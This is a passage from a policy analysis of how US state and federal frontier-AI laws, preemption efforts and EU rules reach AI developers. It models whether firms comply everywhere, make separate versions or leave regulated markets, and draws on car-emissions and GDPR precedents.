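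Trump's December 2025 executive order pursued the same end without Congress. It created the litigation task force and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order named only one state law, Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). xAI sued over that act in April 2026, and its claims included the dormant Commerce Clause, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. When the Justice Department joined the suit, it relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The department's complaint in this case, its most prominent, did not mention interstate effects, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging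 Colorado AI Act*, although the order had told the department to challenge state laws for burdening interstate commerce.

Colorado replaced the act in May, before any court had ruled on it. In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with federal rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, responded that the commission has no power to override state law. An executive order alone cannot do so either, so SB 53 will stay in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress acts.

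| Measure | Effect on state AI laws | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and withheld grants | In force, with no court ruling against SB 53 or RAISE |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Would override laws on developing models for three years | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Would bar new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | In committee in the House; lapses when this Congress ends in January |
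| Senate draft, September 2026 | Would override state AI laws | Under negotiation; no text as of mid-September |
| Trahan's plan, November 2026 | Would override only weaker state laws | Proposal for rewriting the FRONTIER Act |

The June draft, by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model but not laws on use or deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). SB 53 contains both kinds of rule. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but California could have argued that SB 53's transparency report requirement survived because it applies only when a developer deploys a model. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation,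 said the draft would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal ceiling. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its override was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good as written.

In July the pair turned the draft's safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as the Act's targets. The word "new" might defeat that purpose, since SB 53's obligations have applied since January 2026 and California could argue that they aren't new. The laws Becerra has promised for January would clearly be new.

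The September Senate draft goes further than either House text. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of some models. Trahan moved in the other direction on 19 November, after Democrats had won the House, with a new plan for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand. If Congress worded this clearly enough, it could also protect those state laws from challenges under the dormant Commerce Clause. Someone would still have to decide whether, for example, Illinois's audits are more protective than the federal ones.

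### Whom a federal law would cover

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a frontier model or begun to. The definition does not mention where the company is based or where it trains its models. The bill defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party in interstate or foreign commerce. In American law, foreign commerce means commerce between the United States and other countries, so a Hangzhou firm with American customers would count and one that sells only in China would not. The bill would therefore impose duties on foreign companies that do business in the American market, using the kind of wording that SB 53 lacks.

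Courts might narrow a federal law regulating AI models offered in the United States, because they presume that federal statutes stop at the border. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court said that a general reference to foreign commerce does not overcome that presumption. Selling Americans access to a model would probably count as domestic conduct, but courts might treat a duty to manage the risks of an unreleased model in a Hangzhou laboratory as extraterritorial.

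The bill's size tests would leave out more foreign developers than its definition of a frontier developer suggests. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, which Kimi K3 probably did not reach, and lets officials raise the number but not lower it. A large developer must have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The spending test looks like a good way to catch well-funded start-ups with few sales, but it counts only spending "paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce". Read literally, that includes nearly everything OpenAI spends and leaves out what DeepSeek pays its engineers in Hangzhou, though chips bought from an American company would count. An American laboratory could therefore qualify as a large developer, and have more obligations, when a foreign one with the same budget does not.

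The bill is stronger than the state laws on hosting. The Secretary of Commerce could order the suspension of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would bind anyone who knew of it and acted "in concert or participation" with the developer. That phrase might well cover an American cloud company that rented out the model for a Chinese laboratory. A company that downloaded the weights without dealing with the laboratory could argue that it was acting alone.

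### Equal treatment in trade law

A federal law that covered foreign developers would also have to respect American trade commitments. The World Trade Organization's agreement on services requires members to treat foreign suppliers no less favourably than domestic ones in the sectors they have opened, and the United States has opened computer services. This duty also covers state measures, so California could much more easily require a safety report from DeepSeek if it required the same report from OpenAI.

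Trade tribunals have accepted rules that cover production abroad when governments apply them evenly. The United States banned imports of shrimp from countries whose fleets did not protect sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim but ruled against the ban, partly because the United States had given Latin American and Caribbean countries more time and help than Asian ones. The United States then revised its treatment of the Asian countries, and the Appellate Body upheld the ban in 2001. The United States had a similar problem when Antigua challenged its ban on internet gambling. In 2005 the Appellate Body accepted that the ban protected public morals, but the United States could not show that an exception for bets on horse races also applied to foreign companies.

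A rule aimed only at Chinese models would have to rely on the exceptions for national security. A state that wrote such a rule would also face an obstacle in US law. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies doing business with Burma, because Congress had already set its own policy on sanctions. A state law can fail even if it doesn't single out a country. California required every insurer operating there to disclose policies that it or its affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors could claim on them. The Court struck that law down in 2003, by five votes to four, because it interfered with the President's agreements with European governments. If a president negotiated an AI safety agreement with China, a Chinese laboratory could use this ruling to challenge a state law that interfered with the agreement.

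Neutral wording in its laws has done little to protect the European Union from American pressure. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, applies to companies by size, but five of the first seven that the Commission designated were American. In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and rules that burden American companies, and in August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that kept them. Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that the US mission to the EU had also written to European governments to oppose the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI models. After the Commission fined X in December 2025, the US Trade Representative threatened European service companies, including the French AI developer Mistral. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former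 commissioner who helped write the EU's digital rules, from entering the United States.

None of these steps required a WTO ruling, and the EU would struggle to get one against them. The Appellate Body has lacked the members to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. Washington would find it awkward to keep objecting to Europe's rules if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act. The act would require a French laboratory above its thresholds to publish a framework and submit to audits to keep its American customers.

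## Comply everywhere, make a separate version, or leave the market

A French laboratory above the FRONTIER Act's thresholds could avoid the act by giving up its American customers. If it kept them, it would have to decide whether to follow the American rules everywhere it sells or only in the United States. Every company covered by a market-based rule faces these choices, which determine how far the rule changes what companies do in places that never adopted it. The best-documented example is the car industry, which has faced them over California's exhaust standards since the 1960s.

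### The California effect

In *Trading up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how strict standards spread from large markets to others, which he called the California effect. Earlier writers had mostly expected trade to lower environmental standards, because governments would relax their rules to keep local industry competitive.

*Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* (Perkins and Neumayer, 2010) describes how a product standard can spread abroad. When a government bans products that fail its standard, foreign manufacturers that want to sell there redesign their products. Making one design for all markets is cheaper than making two, so they sell the compliant design at home as well. This gives them a reason to lobby their own government for the same standard, because local rivals that never exported would have to pay to catch up. In the 1980s German carmakers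 were already building cars to meet American limits, which strengthened the German government's support for tighter limits across the European Community. These limits gave German firms an advantage over some European rivals, at least for a while.

Perkins and Neumayer also tested the idea on developing countries. Those that exported more cars and parts to markets with strict standards tended to have stricter standards themselves, and so did those with more foreign investment in their car industries. Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, found a similar pattern in 129 countries over twenty years and attributed it to countries' efforts to stay competitive as exporters. Perkins and Neumayer blamed the mixed results of earlier studies of trade in general on data that lumped together every industry and trading partner. They chose car standards partly because manufacturers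 have strong reasons to sell the same design everywhere, so their result may not apply to products that are easier to vary.

In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles but allowed California, which already had some, to ask for a waiver. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must grant the waiver unless it finds one of three specified faults. According to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025), California has made more than 100 requests, and the agency has refused only one. Other states can adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly and give manufacturers two years' notice.

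Seventeen states and the District of Columbia have adopted at least some of California's vehicle emissions standards. California alone accounts for about 12% of American vehicle sales, according to the World Economic Forum's *Four major car companies have joined California in tightening emissions* (2019). California and the states that copy it accounted for about 40% of new cars and light trucks registered in 2023.

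When other states copied California's car emission rules, manufacturers changed what they did in the rest of the country. California adopted a demanding programme for low-emission cars in 1990. It required 2% of the cars that large manufacturers sold there in 1998 to produce no emissions, rising to 10% in 2003. Massachusetts, New York and Maine adopted the programme within three years, and other northeastern states pledged to follow. In 1993 the manufacturers offered to sell cars cleaner than federal law required in the other 49 states if the northeastern states dropped California's programme, especially its zero-emission quota. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) treats the offer as proof that manufacturers will spend heavily to avoid different rules in different states.

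The agreement took more than four years to negotiate. EPA's *Control of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (1998) explained that the agency could not impose the cleaner standards itself before the 2004 model year, so the program depended on manufacturers and states joining voluntarily. The program let companies design and test their cars to one set of standards nationwide. Four states, including New York and Massachusetts, refused to give up the zero-emission quota.

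Manufacturers were willing to sell cleaner petrol engines everywhere, partly to avoid having to sell electric cars in more states. Petrol engines turned out to be much easier to clean up than California's regulators had expected, but electric cars remained expensive. In 2000 the regulators estimated the extra cost of an electric car that could use a freeway at about $20,000. They repeatedly weakened the quota for electric cars.

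Manufacturers have since split over California's rules. In 2019, while the Trump administration was planning looser federal standards, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet a stricter greenhouse gas limit nationwide. Volvo later joined them, and the California Air Resources Board's *Framework Agreements on Clean Cars* says the commitments run through the 2026 model year. In return, the companies got more flexibility and an extra year to meet the targets, according to IVN's *Five automakers finalize deal with California to clean up car emissions*. But Toyota, General Motors and others lobbied against the state's plan to end sales of new petrol cars after 2035, and Congress cancelled the state's authority for it in 2025.

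That was one of three waivers that Congress disapproved in May 2025, and the EPA sent Congress four more in June 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026). A federal judge blocked the attempt on 2 September. One of the four waivers dated from 2009 (Shepardson, 2026). California's influence over cars has therefore depended on federal permission as well as on the size of its market. SB 53 needs no waiver, but Congress could override it too.

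### Five conditions for a Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, applied the idea to the European Union. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU exports its standards without needing treaties or other governments' cooperation. She calls the effect de facto when companies adopt the European standard worldwide and de jure when other governments copy it. In an interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, listed five conditions:

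- The market is large and rich enough that few global companies can afford to abandon it.
- The government has the institutions to write detailed rules and enforce them.
- It chooses strict rules. A company that already meets a stricter standard elsewhere has nothing to change.
- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move. Consumers stay where they are, whereas capital can go to another country.
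- Companies find it too costly or difficult to treat the regulated market differently from the rest. Bradford calls this non-divisibility.

The fourth condition is the theoretical case for regulating AI models where they are offered. A company can move a training run to another state or country, as it can move capital, but it can't move its customers.

California meets the other conditions less fully than the EU does. It has about 40 million residents, compared with about 450 million in the EU. The EU has an AI Office to supervise model developers, whereas California relies on its Attorney General and an emergency-services office. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) adds that the EU's strong reputation as a regulator makes other governments more likely to model their laws on its own. California's influence on AI companies will probably depend more on other states following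 it, as its influence on carmakers did.

Bradford gives several reasons why a company may be unable or unwilling to divide its markets. Some are legal. Two companies can't merge in Europe and stay separate in America, so the strictest competition authority can stop the whole deal. Others are technical, as when a company can't easily separate Europeans' data from everyone else's. Sometimes a company could divide production but would lose too many economies of scale. A company may also fear telling customers outside Europe that it protects them less.

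### The firm's choice

A simple model shows when a firm will choose each option. Let P be the firm's yearly profit from the regulated market before the cost of the rule, and C the cost of complying there. Making a separate version for that market costs an additional S. Applying the rule in other markets instead costs D, because the product becomes slower, more expensive or less useful for customers whose governments do not require the rule.

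- Complying everywhere yields P − C − D.
- Making a separate version yields P − C − S.
- Leaving the market yields 0.

The table gives an example of each outcome, in millions of dollars a year.

| Example | P | C | S | D | Comply everywhere | Separate version | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, large seller | 100 | 20 | 60 | 5 | **75** | 20 | 0 |
| Ban on a popular feature, large seller | 100 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 30 | **70** | 0 |
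| Safety framework, small seller | 15 | 20 | 60 | 5 | −10 | −65 | **0** |

The firm compares S with D to decide whether to offer one version or two. It stays in the market only if P is greater than C plus the smaller of S and D. A bigger market therefore makes leaving less likely, but does not by itself give the firm a reason to follow the rule elsewhere.

When other governments copy a rule, a company has a reason to comply everywhere, because fewer of its sales fall outside the rule. If California were the only state with a strict car standard, a manufacturer that built every car to it would exceed the legal requirement on about 88% of its American sales. When the copying states bring the regulated share to 40%, that figure falls to 60%. If D is proportional to the sales outside the rule, it falls by about a third.

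In the safety framework example, the large and small sellers face the same C, S and D, but only the large one stays in the market. The large seller might be an American laboratory with many Californian subscribers, and the small one a Chinese laboratory that earns nearly all its money at home. If the Chinese laboratory leaves, California's rule has removed a competitor from the state's market without making that laboratory's model any safer.

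D can also be negative. Siegmann and Anderljung point out in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that customers outside Europe may take compliance with European rules as a sign that a product is trustworthy. A hospital in Singapore, for example, might prefer a supplier that has already passed European checks. The supplier would then gain from complying everywhere even if making a separate version cost nothing.

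Firms often don't know in advance how much a market's rules will cost them, so waiting can be better than entering immediately or leaving for good. Suppose a firm would earn 100 from a market before that cost and needs no separate version. If the regulator accepts its product, the cost is 20. If the regulator objects after launch, fines and redesign raise the cost to 300. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the average cost is 160, so launching immediately loses an average of 60. If the firm instead waits for the regulator's decision and launches only if the product is accepted, it makes 80 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average gain of 40 before subtracting the sales lost while waiting.

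In the model, a firm that stays in the market obeys the rule. A firm that stays but breaks the rule keeps P minus the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If that chance is one in ten and the fine is SB 53's maximum of $1 million, the expected penalty for one violation is $100,000, which is less than a compliance programme costs. The expected penalty may be close to zero for a developer without American assets, as it was for Clearview in Europe. Large American companies have other reasons to comply, including lawsuits under older laws and the risk of losing customers over bad publicity.

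### Which AI duties a developer can confine to one place

A safety framework is hard to divide by territory. A company can't protect its model weights from theft for Californians alone. A single assessment of whether a model could help someone build a weapon applies equally to users in California and Germany. Once the company publishes its framework, anyone in the world can read it.

The same is true of the yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its framework has to examine the company's staff, records and security, none of which are specific to Illinois. A large developer's audit for Illinois will therefore cover the whole company.

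These duties therefore tend to apply everywhere or not at all, but that is a poor guide to how much they change what developers do. D is small partly because SB 53 lets developers write their own frameworks, and several laboratories already had one. The duty will affect a company more if it had no framework or had kept its commitments vague.

Developers can limit restrictions on features to one market much more easily, because they can tell roughly where their users are. They can turn off a voice mode or an agent that makes purchases by changing settings, without removing it for users elsewhere. In the model, S is small and D may be large, so the firm makes a separate version.

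Until training starts, a company can apply a country's data rules to that country's data alone. If a law forbids training on residents' messages, the company can leave out their accounts. Once it has trained on the messages, it can't remove their influence for users in one country, and a model without them would require another training run. Siegmann and Anderljung call such a split "early forking" because the developer has to change something fundamental at an early stage and then maintain two products in parallel.

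Legislators can try to prevent companies from making a separate version for each market, as the EU has with copyright. According to one of the EU AI Act's recitals, any provider that places a model on the European market must have a copyright policy, wherever it trains the model. A company in California that followed the recital would have to respect European publishers' refusals when it collected training text, and its American customers would get the resulting model too. This might put the company at a large disadvantage, since competitors could use the text under more permissive rules elsewhere. The company may prefer to argue that European copyright law does not govern what it does in California.

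### Two forecasts for the EU AI Act

In August 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung expected part of it to have a de facto Brussels effect, meaning that companies would follow it outside Europe too. They expected this mainly of the requirements on matters such as risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as medical devices and some systems for managing workers. They estimated that such products made up 5–15% of the European AI market. They thought the effect less likely for products that companies already adapt to each country, such as credit scoring. They also expected other governments to copy parts of the act, and thought China more likely to do so than the United States.

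Alex Engler was more doubtful in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, published the same year. He agreed about AI built into machines, medical devices and other regulated products, because a factory saves money by running one production line. He also expected a global effect on platforms such as LinkedIn, whose algorithms learn from a single worldwide network of users. But he wrote that code is "far more flexible" than a conveyor belt. A company that builds hiring software for individual employers makes many separate models anyway, and he thought it would follow the European rules only for European clients.

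The two sides disagreed mainly about the cost of making a separate version. That cost is high if the developer has to build the two versions separately from an early stage, and low if it was already going to make a new model for each client. Each side was probably right about some products, but neither was thinking mainly of chatbots that one company offers to the whole world. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months after Siegmann and Anderljung published their report. They had suggested that the EU's AI Act might affect foundation models, whose developers would want products built on them to meet European requirements by default. Legislators later added duties for such models.

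The main test of either forecast has barely begun. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until December 2027. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, gives some early evidence from a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that mention the AI Act in their public disclosures have headquarters outside the EU, and more of these are American than any other nationality.

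Mentions of the act in annual reports show that foreign companies are paying attention to it. But a company that sells in Europe would mention the act even if it planned to comply only there, so these mentions are not evidence of a de facto Brussels effect, in which companies apply the European rules to customers elsewhere. The article also says that American companies responded to earlier European laws by redesigning only their services for Europe.

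Governments have copied less of the EU AI Act than Siegmann and Anderljung expected. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, cited Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and a Brazilian bill as signs of European influence, but noted that China had largely gone its own way and that South Korea and Japan had avoided the act's stricter requirements. Colorado has since replaced its law. Crum also pointed out that the declaration from the Paris AI summit in February 2025 did not mention the act as an inspiration, and that the United States and Britain refused to sign it.

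Crum offers a different account, experimentalist governance, in which regulators who don't yet know what works try different rules, watch one another and copy selectively, without any of them setting the standard for the rest. He thinks this suits AI better because its risks are less certain than those of older digital services, and because a few giant companies may not dominate the market as they did with online platforms. The American states' frontier laws fit this account fairly well.

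### Withheld models and delayed launches

Meta has withheld some of its Llama models from the EU. In July 2024 it said it would not release its next multimodal model, which would handle images as well as text, there, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, withheld rights to the multimodal versions from people living in the EU and companies with their main place of business there. They could still use the smaller text-only versions. The licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, contained the same exclusion, which covered every model because all were multimodal.

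The exclusion did not apply to people using a product that someone else had built on the model, so a company in Ohio could put Llama 4 into an app and offer the app in Paris. Meta also could not stop a researcher in Munich from downloading the weights, although using them would breach the licence. Meta gave up some European developers but kept some European users, which falls between making a separate version and leaving the market.

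Meta's main complaint in 2024 concerned privacy law, and specifically whether it could train on Europeans' posts. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. Other laws also lay behind several of the best-known delays:

| Product | First launch | Launch in the EU | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | Irish privacy regulator wanted more information |
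| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | Irish privacy regulator's objections to training on users' posts |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | OpenAI did not blame a specific law |

All four products reached Europe within eighteen months. The delays look like the case in the model where a company waits for an answer, because the companies returned when they knew more about what regulators would accept. Meta AI also returned as a separate, text-only version that Meta said it had not trained on European users' data. Two months later, in May 2025, Meta began training on European adults' public posts, after giving them a way to object.

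The evidence is limited because a company may delay a launch for lack of computing capacity or translations, and it has an interest in blaming regulators. Apple, for example, was in dispute with the Commission over the Digital Markets Act when it made its announcement. Still, European customers did have to wait, so OpenAI had reason to worry in 2024 that SB 1047 would lead companies to hold back models from California.

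SB 53 has not led to a comparable withdrawal by the largest American laboratories, which published frameworks and kept releasing models. Leaving California would have been hard for them, since several have their headquarters and much of their staff there. The Midas Project has filed complaints alleging that OpenAI did not fully comply with the law.

### Who signed the European code

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act still binds companies that don't sign, and they have to show in some other way that they comply. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and, for models with systemic risk, safety and security. The Commission said that companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information, so signing can reduce the work of complying.

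The first list of signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in August 2025, had more than two dozen names, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions overreach. No Chinese developer was on the list.

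xAI's choice is what the model predicts. A safety framework covers the whole company at little cost to sales elsewhere, and xAI needed one for California too. A promise about copyright can restrict the training data for a model that the company sells worldwide, and competitors that make no such promise keep the advantage. Meta's refusal is harder to interpret, since it rejected the safety chapter as well, although it had already published a framework of its own.

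Signing the code does not show that a company changed anything outside Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had safety frameworks before the code existed, and its safety chapter drew on practices that AI laboratories had already developed. The companies and the regulator influenced each other, whereas Bradford describes a regulator imposing a standard on reluctant companies.

OpenAI then tried to use its European compliance in California, asking Newsom in August 2025 to treat developers that had signed a parallel scheme, such as the European code, as complying with the state's requirements. The exporters Vogel described lobbied their governments to adopt foreign standards they already met, whereas OpenAI wanted California to accept the foreign standard in place of its own. That would have saved OpenAI the cost of a second set of rules without imposing any cost on competitors that had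 not signed.

Anthropic's support for SB 53 is closer to Vogel's pattern. It had first published a safety framework in 2023, so the bill would require little change from it while obliging rivals to publish one too. The company had also long argued for such rules on safety grounds, and its support does not show which reason mattered more.

### Copying between governments

These laws take their most important number from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then SB 1047 had used the same figure, and the later state laws and the FRONTIER Act kept it.

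New York's legislature wrote much of the RAISE Act independently and passed it before California enacted SB 53. When Governor Hochul signed the act, she presented it as building on California's framework. The 2026 amendments brought its definitions and duties close to SB 53's and dropped stricter provisions such as the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

The California effect usually means that a strict standard leads other jurisdictions to raise theirs, but New York weakened a stricter bill to bring it closer to California's text. A common text is cheaper for companies, and New York may find it easier to defend a law that resembles one already in force, but the state lost the stronger protections. *The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) similarly argued that the EU's AI Act treats threats to fundamental rights with methods designed for unsafe products, and that governments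 copying the Act would copy this weakness.

Illinois started from California's definitions and duties for AI developers and added a yearly outside audit. States that copy California's car emissions standards can't make additions like this because federal law requires them to adopt the standards unchanged, so a manufacturer never faces more than two sets. No similar rule stops each state from adding its own duties for AI developers.

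Companies can end up following a single national practice even when state laws differ slightly. A company that must report an incident to both New York and California will probably prepare one report and meet New York's shorter deadline. An audit done for Illinois would cover the whole company, so a state with under 4% of the country's population could cause every large laboratory to hire an auditor.

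Whether a company complies with an Illinois audit requirement or leaves the state depends on what the Illinois market is worth to it, assuming the requirement applies only to developers active there. Suppose an audit costs $2 million a year and Illinois provides 3.7% of a company's American AI profits, in line with the state's share of the US population. A company with $1 billion of such profits earns $37 million in Illinois and will pay for the audit. A Chinese conglomerate with $20 million earns $740,000 there and will do better to block Illinois users, unless it expects the audit to help it win customers elsewhere.

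Companies that dislike this prospect can ask Congress for a single rule, as carmakers sought a single national standard in 1993. The carmakers had to offer cleaner cars to get the northeastern states to drop their stricter programme, and states were free to refuse the terms, as four did. Congress, however, can impose terms on every state, as the FRONTIER Act would.

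## What market-based rules do to relocation, costs and the lead

### Relocation

A company that dislikes a state's rules can campaign for a single national standard, as the carmakers did, or it can move out. Opponents of SB 1047 warned that companies would leave California. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, predicted in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that departing developers would take their tax revenue with them and that other states would fill the gap.

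The group expected the threat of prosecution to drive developers away. At that stage, SB 1047 required them to certify under penalty of perjury that a model had no hazardous capability, and perjury in California carries up to four years in prison. Jess Miers, the group's legal counsel, added that new developers would have to pay for compliance and monitoring long before they knew whether a product was viable. The legislature removed the perjury penalty in August 2024, but Miers's objection to upfront costs still applied to the final bill.

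Both complaints are about how burdensome the duties are, and moving would not have reduced that burden for a company the bill still covered. A developer in Austin with Californian customers would have had to sign the same certificate and pay for the same monitoring. The prediction holds only if a16z was right that the bill would have applied only to developers in California.

Suppose a San Francisco company with subscribers across the United States moves its headquarters to Austin. If its duties depend on offering a model to Californians, it still owes California the same framework, transparency reports and incident reports. It can end those duties by cutting off its Californian subscribers, but it could have done that without moving. The move therefore saves nothing on compliance, and the company has to pay for new offices and replace staff who refuse to go.

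Some duties do depend on location. SB 53's whistleblower rules probably apply where people work, by the reasoning in *Sullivan v. Oracle*. If the company moved its safety team to Austin, those employees would probably lose the right to sue under the California act. The company would gain little from this unless it planned to retaliate against them.

New York's RAISE Act covers models "developed" in the state as well as those offered there. A Manhattan laboratory that trained a model only for its own use could avoid the act by moving to New Jersey, as long as nobody deployed or operated the model in New York. If it sold the model to New Yorkers, the act would still apply. Developers with few or no local customers therefore have the best legal reason to move.

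Moving abroad might weaken enforcement, but a company that kept its American customers would usually keep bank accounts and contracts in the United States, where a court could still reach them.

A state can also offer benefits only to companies located there. Senator Wiener's office announced SB 1047 together with CalCompute, a public computing cluster for start-ups, researchers and community groups, and SB 53 later set up a consortium to plan it. If the state reserved the cluster for local companies, a start-up that left would still have the same duties towards Californian customers but would lose access to the cheap computing.

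There is no well-documented case of a frontier developer leaving California because of an AI law. Elon Musk announced in July 2024 that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas, but he blamed a law about schools and pupils' gender identity, and he endorsed SB 1047 the following month. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California because of opposition to the company's restructuring. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. More than 150 executives from companies such as Airbus, Renault and Siemens warned in a 2023 open letter that the EU's AI Act could push innovative companies abroad. The Act would still apply to a company that moved abroad but kept selling in Europe.

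The clearest relocation by an AI company involved rules that, unlike market-based ones, depend on a company's location. Manus, a start-up from China that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Press reports linked the move to American restrictions on both investment in Chinese AI companies and the sale of advanced chips to them.

Wiener argued from experience that companies would stay. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, he recalled that some people in the industry had declared Miami and Austin the new centres of technology, but San Francisco recovered while California kept regulating. The AI boom drove much of that recovery, so the episode shows that a concentration of talent can outweigh the cost of regulation, which may still be substantial. A count of departures also misses founders who never opened an office in California.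 Some may have misread the law, while others may have wanted a state with fewer rules. Wiener's point about the trigger would not have changed the minds of the second group.

### Equal costs, unequal burdens

The cost of complying with a rule can affect two companies that stay in the market very differently. Suppose developers A and B each have worldwide revenue of $1 billion a year and make a 20% profit on all their sales before the cost of a new rule. A earns 80% of its revenue in the regulated market, and B earns 10%. The rule costs each of them $50 million a year, however many customers they have.

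| Millions of dollars a year | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Sales in the regulated market | 800 | 100 |
| Profit there before the rule | 160 | 20 |
| Cost per dollar of sales there | 6.25 cents | 50 cents |
| Worldwide profit if it complies | 150 | 150 |
| Worldwide profit if it leaves | 40 | 180 |

B pays eight times as much as A for each sale in the regulated market. If both recovered the cost from customers there, A would add $1.25 to a $20 subscription and B would add $10. B could not compete at that price, so the rule would protect A in its main market.

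B leaves the market because leaving loses it $20 million of profit, which is less than the $50 million cost of compliance. A would lose $160 million by leaving, so it stays and complies. A therefore loses a quarter of its profit and B loses a tenth. If A then won all of B's former customers at the same margin, it would recover $20 million, but its loss would still be $30 million, compared with B's $20 million.

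Whether A or B leaves depends on the cost of the rule as well as the split in sales. B leaves if the rule costs more than $20 million, and A leaves only if it costs more than $160 million. At $10 million, both would stay and lose the same amount, although B would still pay more per sale.

A required delay before release has a different effect. Suppose a new model raises a developer's sales by 25%, and the rule requires 60 days of testing before anyone can offer it in the regulated market. A loses about $33 million in extra revenue there over the 60 days. B loses about $4 million, because it can launch everywhere else on schedule. Neither can overtake the other in the regulated market, since both have to wait, but B earns more from its new model in the meantime.

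The delay could hurt B more if it publishes its weights, because it can't release them in one country and hold them back in another. It would have to either wait everywhere and lose about $41 million in revenue, or launch elsewhere and accept that people in the regulated market would download the model. A foreign developer with few assets within the regulator's reach would probably launch elsewhere.

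An American laboratory resembles developer A much more under a federal law than under a California one. California has about 12% of the American population, so a laboratory with customers spread evenly over the country earns far less than 80% of its revenue there. A national rule therefore gives American laboratories less choice about paying the costs of compliance, though it also reaches foreign laboratories more effectively.

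Chinese developers also differ in how much they depend on foreign markets. MiniMax disclosed before its listing that more than 70% of its revenue came from outside mainland China, while Zhipu earned most of its revenue at home. If many foreign markets adopted similar rules, MiniMax would lose a lot of revenue by leaving them, but Zhipu could leave much more easily.

### Evidence from European privacy law

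The GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, is the best-studied example of a market-based rule for technology companies. It applies to companies inside the European Union and to foreign ones that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. Economists have measured what happened to apps, companies that supply websites, and investment in start-ups.

Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019 in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They found that GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Because a simple count gives an abandoned torch app the same weight as a popular game, they also modelled how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them. They estimated that app use and the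 benefit to consumers would both fall by about a third in the long run. Developers can't predict which new apps will become popular, so much of that loss comes from apps that were never launched.

The estimate comes from comparing the store before and after the law. The store serves the whole world, and the law covered any app offered to Europeans, so there was no clearly unaffected group of apps to compare against. Other changes in the store that year could account for part of the fall.

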